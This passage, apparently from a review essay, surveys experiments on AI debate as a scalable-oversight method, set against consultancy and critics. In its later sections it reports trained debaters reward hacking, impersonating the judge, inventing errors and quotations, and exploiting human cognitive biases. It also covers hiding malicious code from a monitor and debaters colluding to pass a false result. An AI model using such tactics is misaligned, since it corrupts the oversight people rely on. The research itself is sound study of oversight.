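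So debate shifts the objection to the judge's instructions and the choice of judges. One advantage is that people can read the instructions, argue about them and change them, whereas a robot's initial beliefs about θ are much harder for an outsider to inspect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would probably welcome this shift. They argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated. They also point out that RLHF evaluators already judge answers by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, not by their personal preferences. A debate judge with good instructions would do something similar.

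The move also creates a difficulty that CIRL doesn't have in the same form, because debaters earn their reward by changing the judge's mind. If Alice misleads the judge about the passport, Bob can show the judge the office's processing times, but he may have nothing false to point to if she makes the judge feel that only timid people choose beaches. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people first said which choice they considered rational in a puzzle about gambling. The researchers then argued for one of the answers, and some participants changed their minds. They may have understood the puzzle better or just given in to a persuasive argument.

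Irving and colleagues propose asking the judge for her opinion after each statement, because a debate has failed if she is still changing sides at the end. This would identify a judge who can't make up her mind, but it wouldn't show whether a judge who has settled on Alaska now knows more about what she wants or has come to want something else.

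## Whether opposing arguments help a weaker judge

Debate can reward honesty only if judges tend to side with the truth. Researchers can test this without training the debaters. They take a question with a known answer, ask a capable model or a person to argue for each side, and count how often a weaker judge picks the right answer. Irving and colleagues did this in 2018 with pixels as the arguments. Later experiments used arguments in words, and their results conflict, partly because researchers compared debate with different baselines.

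### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In most experiments, they assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The 68 participants first said whether a claim was true. They then either followed a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single copy, before answering again. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

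Splitting the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant was right shows where most of this ten-point lead comes from:

| The consultant argued for | Sessions | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 37% |
| Either | 448 | 60% |

If the consultant had been right 80% of the time and people had responded to it the same way, their accuracy would have been 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 37%, or about 75%, which is better than debate. The two methods would tie if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating the usual consultant shows only that hearing two sides of an argument is better than hearing one side that is often wrong.

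In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This baseline is much harder to beat because current models usually choose the right answer, but it has the opposite flaw. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI system tells her. In their check on school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right just as often without overseeing anything. She would have no protection against a model with a reason to lie. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term "open consultancy" in 2024, had in mind a consultant trained to persuade the judge. That would be a tougher test, but most experiments leave out the training.

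Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on how often the consultant happens to be honest. The agent score difference (ASD) compares how well an AI system does with the judge when it argues for the truth and when it argues for a falsehood:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing a system argue for it, and p_false is the probability that she gives the false answer after hearing a system argue for that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A positive ASD means a system rewarded for persuading the judge does better by being honest.

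The same idea leads to a different reading of the COVID-19 study. Participants sided with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, so it gained 21 percentage points by being honest. In the debates, the honest side won 70% of the time and the dishonest side 30%, a difference of 40 points. A consultant that is usually right may therefore give people more correct answers than a debate would, but debate gives an AI system a stronger incentive to be honest. Which comparison matters depends on whether the judge's decisions are used to answer questions or to train the AI system.

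Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a version based on squared errors, which works out as twice the difference between the two probabilities. Halving their results gives the lead that an honest system had:

| What the judge hears | Lead from honesty, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A debate (four versions) | 68 to 71 |
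| Nothing | 62 |
| One argument, with no chance to ask questions | 61 |
| A consultant who answers questions (four versions) | 14 to 18 |

The judge did far worse when it could question the consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation let the consultant manipulate the judge, though they also gave the consultant different instructions from those they gave the system that made a single argument. The test was a small demonstration. Its measure assumes that a model told to lie does so in much the same way as a truly dishonest one, and because the measure is an average, it can hide a rare lie with disastrous consequences.

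### Debaters who can see what the judge can't

The first experiments with verbal debate used reading comprehension. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a passage. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success when only the debaters could see the story and quote from it. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single person argued for an assigned answer. When AI systems did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy.

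The AI debaters were poor at finding useful quotations, and 35% of the text they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in the human debates. They were also much less convincing than people when arguing for a wrong answer, which helps explain why judges did so well with AI consultants. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the passage from the judge and found that debate beat consultancy. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right.

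When the text is hidden from the judge, a debater who quotes the decisive sentence gives her evidence she couldn't otherwise get. This doesn't show that debate would help her find a mistake in a proof she can already read. In a separate 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues had weak models judge stronger ones on tasks such as maths, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything. Debate did not consistently beat either open consultancy or letting the judge answer alone. Judges did better with debate when the model they were overseeing was wrong, and worse when it was right.

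### A critic who is better than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. A strong model writes a solution and argues for it. A critic, played by the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same procedure without the critic.

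The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. It scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it never catches a mistake.

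| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the solution itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

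The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two results are not. The first gain falls to 7.3 points when the judge gets simpler instructions, because those instructions improve its performance without a critic. The last column covers only cases where the judge reached the correct verdict.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is valuable for training because approving a wrong solution rewards a system for flawed work.

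To explain the split, Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges often stopped checking once they had a critic. The critic's advantage over the judge was also only 0.7 points in one of these pairings and slightly negative in the other.

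The models in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than finding them. They solved 60–74% of the problems but correctly assessed 76–91% of the solutions. People often expect debate to help for this reason, but it had no effect in two of the pairings, so this gap alone doesn't explain when debate helps.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions are a hypothesis, since they tested only five pairings. The successful pairings met both conditions and the others met neither, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones.

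The gains are also useful for oversight only if the critic says what it believes, because in the successful pairings the judge had in effect caught up with the critic, scoring within three points of it. Nobody had trained these critics to win, and when they made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions and seldom invented objections. A developer would still need to know what happens when the critic has a reason to mislead.

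### People who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge's false beliefs. The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and made sure that about half of their participants had a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic passenger aircraft never existed would be likely to get a narrower question wrong, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted a supersonic market or only paid for early research.

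Each participant in the main experiment answered a narrow question, read a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In a separate group, a consultant argued for an assigned answer, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The study had 507 participants across five experiments, but the percentages for these two groups correspond to only 92 and 80 people. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could easily happen by chance in groups this small. The debate group's improvement is better evidence than the comparison with consultancy. Another group read a debate on one question, then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than guessing.

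Combining participants' judgements improved accuracy more than discussion did. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Participants who discussed the debate scored 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Rahman and colleagues also recruited people by belief, so that half accepted the mainstream view of COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics was not significant. Much of the benefit for people with mainstream views was that debate protected them from a bad consultant. They gave up a correct answer in 23% of consultancy sessions and 9% of debates.

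People tend to do better with debate than with a consultant who often argues for the wrong answer. The evidence for debate's advantage is weaker when the consultant is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. All could chat with a language model that was right on three questions out of four, and they knew it was usually right. Half first read arguments for both possible answers.

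Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others were right 69% of the time. The arguments did not make people improve significantly more, and neither group beat the model, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, as in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main result. People who had read both sides also moved less towards the model's answer in general, which is sensible if one distrusts the model but lowers accuracy when the model is usually right.

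Their second study shows a problem that debate would have to overcome, though it did not test debate. After reading an answer from GPT-4, 106 people spent about 20 minutes on each question researching it online. Half also had a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Ten others, who did the research without any AI answer, also scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106.

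Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. They point out that a judge may guess which side a model favours without being told. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe, for instance, knows that the model will claim to be safe. She may then read the whole debate with that answer in mind.

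### Models as judges

RLAIF relies on models as judges, so it matters whether debate helps them too. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. Here are the results for six of them when they judged without any instruction about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
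| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of the models had probably learned the facts in training, so the debaters could add little, and the one arguing for the false answer could only make the models less sure of what they had learned. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after reading a consultant's argument.

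To make the models more like the human participants, Carro and colleagues instructed half of the judges to hold a false general belief. Debate then helped two of the five large commercial models significantly, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. It made some others more likely to stick to their beliefs. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%.

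These results are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to a false belief may be following its instructions. Carro and colleagues told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Rahman and colleagues had gotten much better results with a similar method. Their model judges, each playing a person with a particular background and beliefs, were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for a model without such a role.

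Replacing one model with a panel did not reliably help. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three. When copies discussed the question, a lone judge with the right answer switched more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer. Discussion did raise accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges with different models and personas. Carro and colleagues changed the models and personas together, so they can't say which made the difference.

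### A wider gap between judge and debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate how the judge's chances change as the gap in ability grows. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and a stronger opponent, and give each model an Elo rating in each role, as chess players have. If the guard's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H,

$$P(\text{the guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

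The guard has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal, a 36% chance when it is 100 points behind, and a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind.

In debate, the judge is the guard and the debaters are the opponents. Engels and colleagues plotted the ratings against each model's general ability, as measured by a website where people compare models' answers. On questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, more capable judges had higher ratings, but more capable debaters did not. A plausible reason is that a better model argues better for both sides. The results were less encouraging in a game where one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it. Ratings for hiding the function rose steeply with general ability, while ratings for finding it hardly rose.

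A developer could try to cross a large gap in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps make each stage safer, but every stage has to succeed, and three stages that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculate that for a gap of 400 points in general ability, such a chain would succeed 51.7% of the time with debate, and between 9% and 14% of the time with the three other games they studied. The rates are lower for stronger systems.

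Recchia and colleagues question how much the rising line for judges reveals about debate. The questions stayed equally hard throughout, so a more capable judge may simply have known more of the answers. To find out whether debate keeps working as AI systems improve, researchers would have to make the questions harder as the debaters become more capable.

Other results suggest that the effect of debate does not rise or fall steadily as the gap between judge and debaters widens. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate could make judges less accurate when they were much weaker than the debaters or were the same model. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern among their model judges. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them, while the small open models may have been too weak to follow. The researchers consider this tentative because they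 did not vary the gap directly. Their human participants don't fit the pattern well, since they improved even though the gap was presumably widest for them.

### Whether the opposition does the work

Compared with a single argument, debate gives the judge a second opinion, which may oppose the first, and lets the two sides answer each other. Experiments that leave out one of these features give some idea of which ones matter.

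Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first assessment of it. In the successful pairings, this changed between 1% and 6% of verdicts and had no measurable effect on the score. A single independent check therefore gave the judge nearly all the benefit of a debate with less computation. The judge needed someone to examine the solution it was given, since adding a second consultant who also argued for its own answer did not close the gap to debate in preliminary tests on the programming problems.

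Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed the opposition and kept the exchange. Their procedure borrows from mediation:

1. Two expert models answer a question independently, and the process continues only if they disagree.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
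3. Each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker model then reads the discussion and answers the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 graduate-level and expert questions on which exactly one of the two experts was right at the start. In the debate condition, the experts had to defend their first answers. The average results for two pairs of experts and two weak judges were:

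| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two experts who don't see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |
| The better expert alone | 64.6% |

One of the two experts was always right, so a judge who chose between them at random would have scored 50%. These judges scored no higher than that with the debates. They did better when the experts argued separately, which suggests that the exchange confused the judges.

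Collaboration won largely because the experts made the decision instead of the judge. The experts agreed about 98% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, almost always accepted their answer. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the experts agreed on the right answer. A judge who knew which expert was generally better and always trusted that one would have scored slightly higher.

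Whether collaboration beat debate also depended on how strong the judge was. Jiang and colleagues tested three levels of judge with one pair of experts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger levels. Presumably, stronger judges can follow a dispute well enough to learn from it, while weaker ones do better when the experts give them a conclusion.

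Jiang and colleagues assume the experts are honest, and expect a dishonest one to do as much harm in a debate as in a collaboration. This seems too optimistic about collaboration. An honest expert who is collaborating may give in to the dishonest one, so that the judge sees two experts who agree, whereas in a debate someone always argues against the lie. GPT-4o dropped a correct answer for a wrong one in 36% of its decisions, even though nobody was trying to deceive it.

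In these experiments, a well-informed second opinion helped the judge more than the contest between debaters did. This is not surprising when the models have no reason to lie, because an opponent is meant to counter a debater that has such a reason, as debaters trained to win do.

### Where the conflicts come from

Some of the conflicts between these studies come from differences in their tasks. Hiding text from the judge accounts for much of the difference between Khan and colleagues, who found clear gains, and Kenton and colleagues, who did not in their 2024 study. The choice of questions also matters. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that divided the experts, so the judge learned nothing from hearing that somebody disagreed. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree, so whether a critic agreed was useful evidence.

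The baseline can explain why debate beat consultancy by ten points in the COVID-19 study, while opposing arguments made no clear difference in the first study by Recchia and colleagues. The consultant was right about half the time in the COVID-19 study and about three-quarters of the time in the Recchia study. If the COVID-19 consultant had been right 75% of the time, the same participants would have scored about 72% with consultancy, compared with 70% for debate. The baseline can't explain why results differed across the five pairings tested by Elasky and colleagues, because all of them used open consultancy. The most likely cause there is how the critic compared with the judge, and what the judge did with the criticism.

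Differences between judges are the hardest to explain. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people and models gave opposite results on the same debates, but they differed in prior knowledge as well as in reasoning. A fairer comparison would use facts that no model could have seen in training. The evidence on human judges also has a more basic gap. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method helped people more than open consultancy with a leading model. Carro and colleagues did not make that comparison, because they assigned their consultant its answers.

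## What happens when debaters are trained to win

In most of the experiments described so far, the debaters had not been trained to win. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, and that training reinforces whatever behavior wins debates.

Suppose Alice solves a problem and Bob critiques her solution. A judge votes eight times, and each debater's reward is their share of the votes. If the solution contains an error and Bob explains it, he might win seven votes. If the solution is correct and he says so, he earns nothing. But if he invents an error and fools the judge in two of the votes, he earns 0.25. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards him both for finding real errors and for inventing false ones. He would have no incentive to invent errors only if the judge never believed them.

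The first attempts to train language models as debaters assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. A 2023 attempt did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an improvement. But a debater with an assigned answer can't learn to pick a better one. In 2026, researchers began to publish experiments in which the trained system chooses its own answer, as in the original proposal.

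### A frozen judge

In an experiment published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems like those in school competitions. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

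They compared three protocols:

- **Judge alone (RLAIF).** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
- **Debate.** Bob criticises Alice's solution before the judge decides.
- **Debate with a rebuttal.** Alice replies to Bob before the judge decides.

One model played both Alice and Bob. It could reason privately before it wrote, but the judge saw only the finished texts, and Bob's had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In all three protocols, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. In a separate run, they rewarded the model for matching those answers, which gave a rough upper bound on what it could learn.

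| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, but the gain is only two percentage points, based on three training runs with the judge alone and four with debate. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate reaches the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

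The results after the peak matter more. Accuracy fell with the judge alone while the reward kept rising, but it stayed near its peak with debate. On most tasks that need oversight, a developer has no true answers and can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method is valuable if it does little harm when training goes on too long.

### Measuring the judge's decline

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

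$$\text{MCC} = \frac{C_a W_r - C_r W_a}{\sqrt{(C_a + C_r)(W_a + W_r)(C_a + W_a)(C_r + W_r)}}$$

Cₐ is the number of correct solutions that the judge approves, and Cᵣ is the number of correct solutions that it rejects. Wₐ and Wᵣ are the same counts for wrong solutions. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge that guesses scores about 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, 75 of them correct, and then learns to make her wrong solutions more convincing:

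| | Correct: approved / rejected | Wrong: approved / rejected | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 70 / 5 | 10 / 15 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Later | 74 / 1 | 22 / 3 | 77% | 0.24 |

The judge's accuracy drops by only eight points, because most solutions are correct and it approves nearly all of them. The MCC falls by more than half, which better reflects that the judge now lets almost every wrong solution through.

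In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone but held up much longer with debate. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

The hacking was often crude. Without a critic, Alice learned to add remarks to her solutions that seemed to come from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such remarks, and by 60% of the way through, almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, Alice did not develop these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

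Tricks like these may be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, training sped up but the model did worse on held-out problems. This drop in performance was much larger when the model learned from true answers than from the judge. They suggest that a model can exploit a weakness in the judge on almost any problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model a trick that it uses everywhere.

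### A critic with a word limit

Bob's behaviour was less reassuring than Alice's. In one version of the experiment, his instructions were to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often confirmed them early in training but rarely by the end, when he behaved just like a Bob instructed to attack. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems.

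Kenton and colleagues accept some of this. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as hard as he can whether or not his client is guilty, and they would consider the debate successful even if Bob lied, as long as Alice's answers became more accurate. But they also found Bob using bold type and capital letters and demanding that the judge rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", and they regard these tactics as judge hacking.

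The word limit kept this under control. In preliminary runs without it, Bob's criticisms grew longer, he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. The limit also addresses only the judge's known preference for length, and another judge might have weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

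Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, with its reasoning switched off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words. Alice quickly fooled this judge when there was no critic. Debate slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further, bringing accuracy close to the stronger judge's in a plain debate. A rebuttal did not help the stronger judge, just as Elasky and colleagues found with untrained debaters.

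In the debates before the weaker judge, Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice replied with accusations in capital letters. The extra round still made the judge's verdicts more accurate, so a debate can improve a judge's decisions without making the debaters more truthful.

Another result suggests that the judge held debate back, rather than Bob's mathematical ability. The researchers trained Bob separately, using the true answers. He learned to say whether a solution was correct when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from, or too hard to change.

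### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result from a similar experiment, described in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Alice's accuracy rose throughout training, ending higher than when Alice argued without a critic but lower than when the researchers rewarded true answers.

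The judge meanwhile got much worse. In debates where Bob spoke twice, it rejected more and more correct solutions after the first 50 training steps. Bob had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. He sometimes agreed with Alice in his first turn and then called her solution incorrect in his last, when she could no longer reply. When the researchers used the same model for the judge as for the debaters, the judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

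Alice kept improving even though the judge was so often wrong, probably because training compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens those that score above their average. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still score four times as high on average as wrong ones, so training favours them. This stops working if Bob becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, because all of Alice's attempts then get the same score.

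Wells and colleagues show a single training run for each protocol and present the results as an illustration. They also put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the condition without a critic.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve and assess most of its problems before training, and Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells's team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the experiment by Kenton's team, the model still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. Kenton's team also used more capable models.

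The length of the criticisms may matter just as much. A limit of 768 tokens allows about 500 to 600 words, several times Bob's limit in the DeepMind experiment. Bob also dominated the DeepMind debates when he had no word limit, so the two experiments' results may differ more because of how much the critic was allowed to say than because of debate itself.

### Whether the critic needs training

Training runs are expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, used a substitute. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each, and a judge scored every combination. The researchers then calculated what would happen if Alice drew n solutions at random and submitted the one that scored best. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom out of N, the chance that she submits it is

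$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being picked in a single draw and an 18% chance with ten draws. Raising the number of draws, n, therefore imitates the effect of training Alice to please the judge. The same calculation can favour Bob's most damaging criticisms, so the researchers could apply this pressure to either debater separately.

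On programming problems, putting pressure on Alice to persuade the judge without a critic raised her scores from the judge but lowered her accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this. Selecting Bob's most effective criticisms made almost no further difference on these problems or on the study's two other kinds of task. If this also holds in training, developers could use a fixed critic instead of a contest between debaters.

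Kenton and colleagues found the opposite. In their preliminary tests, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and they conclude that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. They also point out that the benefit of debate in their own experiment emerged during training, whereas Gould and colleagues did not train anything.

The substitute leaves out an important part of training. It can only choose among texts that an untrained model would write, and it treats each problem separately, so it couldn't have discovered that impersonating the judge works on nearly every problem. A model in training can discover such tricks. It may also learn what a fixed critic overlooks, and Bob would then need to keep training as well. Gould and colleagues used only 28 problems for their main results and consider the question open. The contrary evidence from DeepMind is also preliminary, so it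 is still unclear how much of debate's benefit comes from training the opponent.

### Arguments that exploit human biases

The judges in these experiments were models. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether similar tricks work on people. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four human tendencies:

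- giving too much weight to whatever comes first (anchoring)
- taking length for quality
- overlooking errors in logic
- trusting technical language

The researchers applied each manipulation to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, to separate its effect from the effect of being right. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

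On average, a manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. A side that would otherwise win half the time would therefore win about 59% of the time. The estimates for the four manipulations ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

Two features of the design limit how far this result applies to trained debaters. Liu and colleagues first tried the manipulated debates on six language models and kept only the debates that moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The average effect of unselected manipulations might be smaller. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent never pointed out a logical error or objected to padding, although debate relies on opponents to do this.

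However, the models were only instructed to use a certain style. A debater trained on thousands of human verdicts might find more effective ways to persuade and adapt them to the person judging.

About 30% of the participants who read a manipulated debate could say which side was manipulated. They chose the manipulated side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. These are correlations, and perhaps more careful readers are both more likely to notice manipulation or cite physical evidence and more likely to judge correctly. The results fit Liu and colleagues' suggestion that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before giving a verdict. Nobody has yet tested this in AI debates.

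Participants were also right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time otherwise, whereas Bob had gained an advantage from speaking last. But each story kept the same speaking order in every version, so differences between the stories may explain part of the gap.

### Why a jury may not help

Asking several unreliable judges instead of one cancels out only random errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore requires a debate's design to keep the outcome safe even when people are systematically wrong about a question.

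The effect that Liu and colleagues measured is systematic, so a jury would magnify it. If the evidence is evenly balanced and a manipulation gives one side a 58.6% chance of winning each juror's vote, a jury of 25 deciding by majority would choose that side about 81% of the time.

Models that judge other models' answers have the same problem, even without a debate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen3 model judged 46.3% of cases correctly with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. On one benchmark, a formula that assumes independent votes mispredicted the accuracy of such juries by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a formula that allows for shared errors.

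Combining different models doesn't necessarily help either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge. It also cites an analysis in which twelve models and a human voter chose between pairs of answers. Even when all twelve models agreed, the voter made the same choice only 60.6% of the time. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence of what a person would choose, though some of the gap must reflect differences in taste.

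Carro and colleagues found that voting made people more accurate after a debate. Juries help when each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and when the jurors make different mistakes. But training a debater to win over a jury can reward it for exploiting the mistakes that jurors share.

### Collusion

Debate produces a useful verdict only if both sides try to win. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, both want a developer to accept a false research result. Alice presents the result, Bob raises only trivial objections, and the judge approves it.

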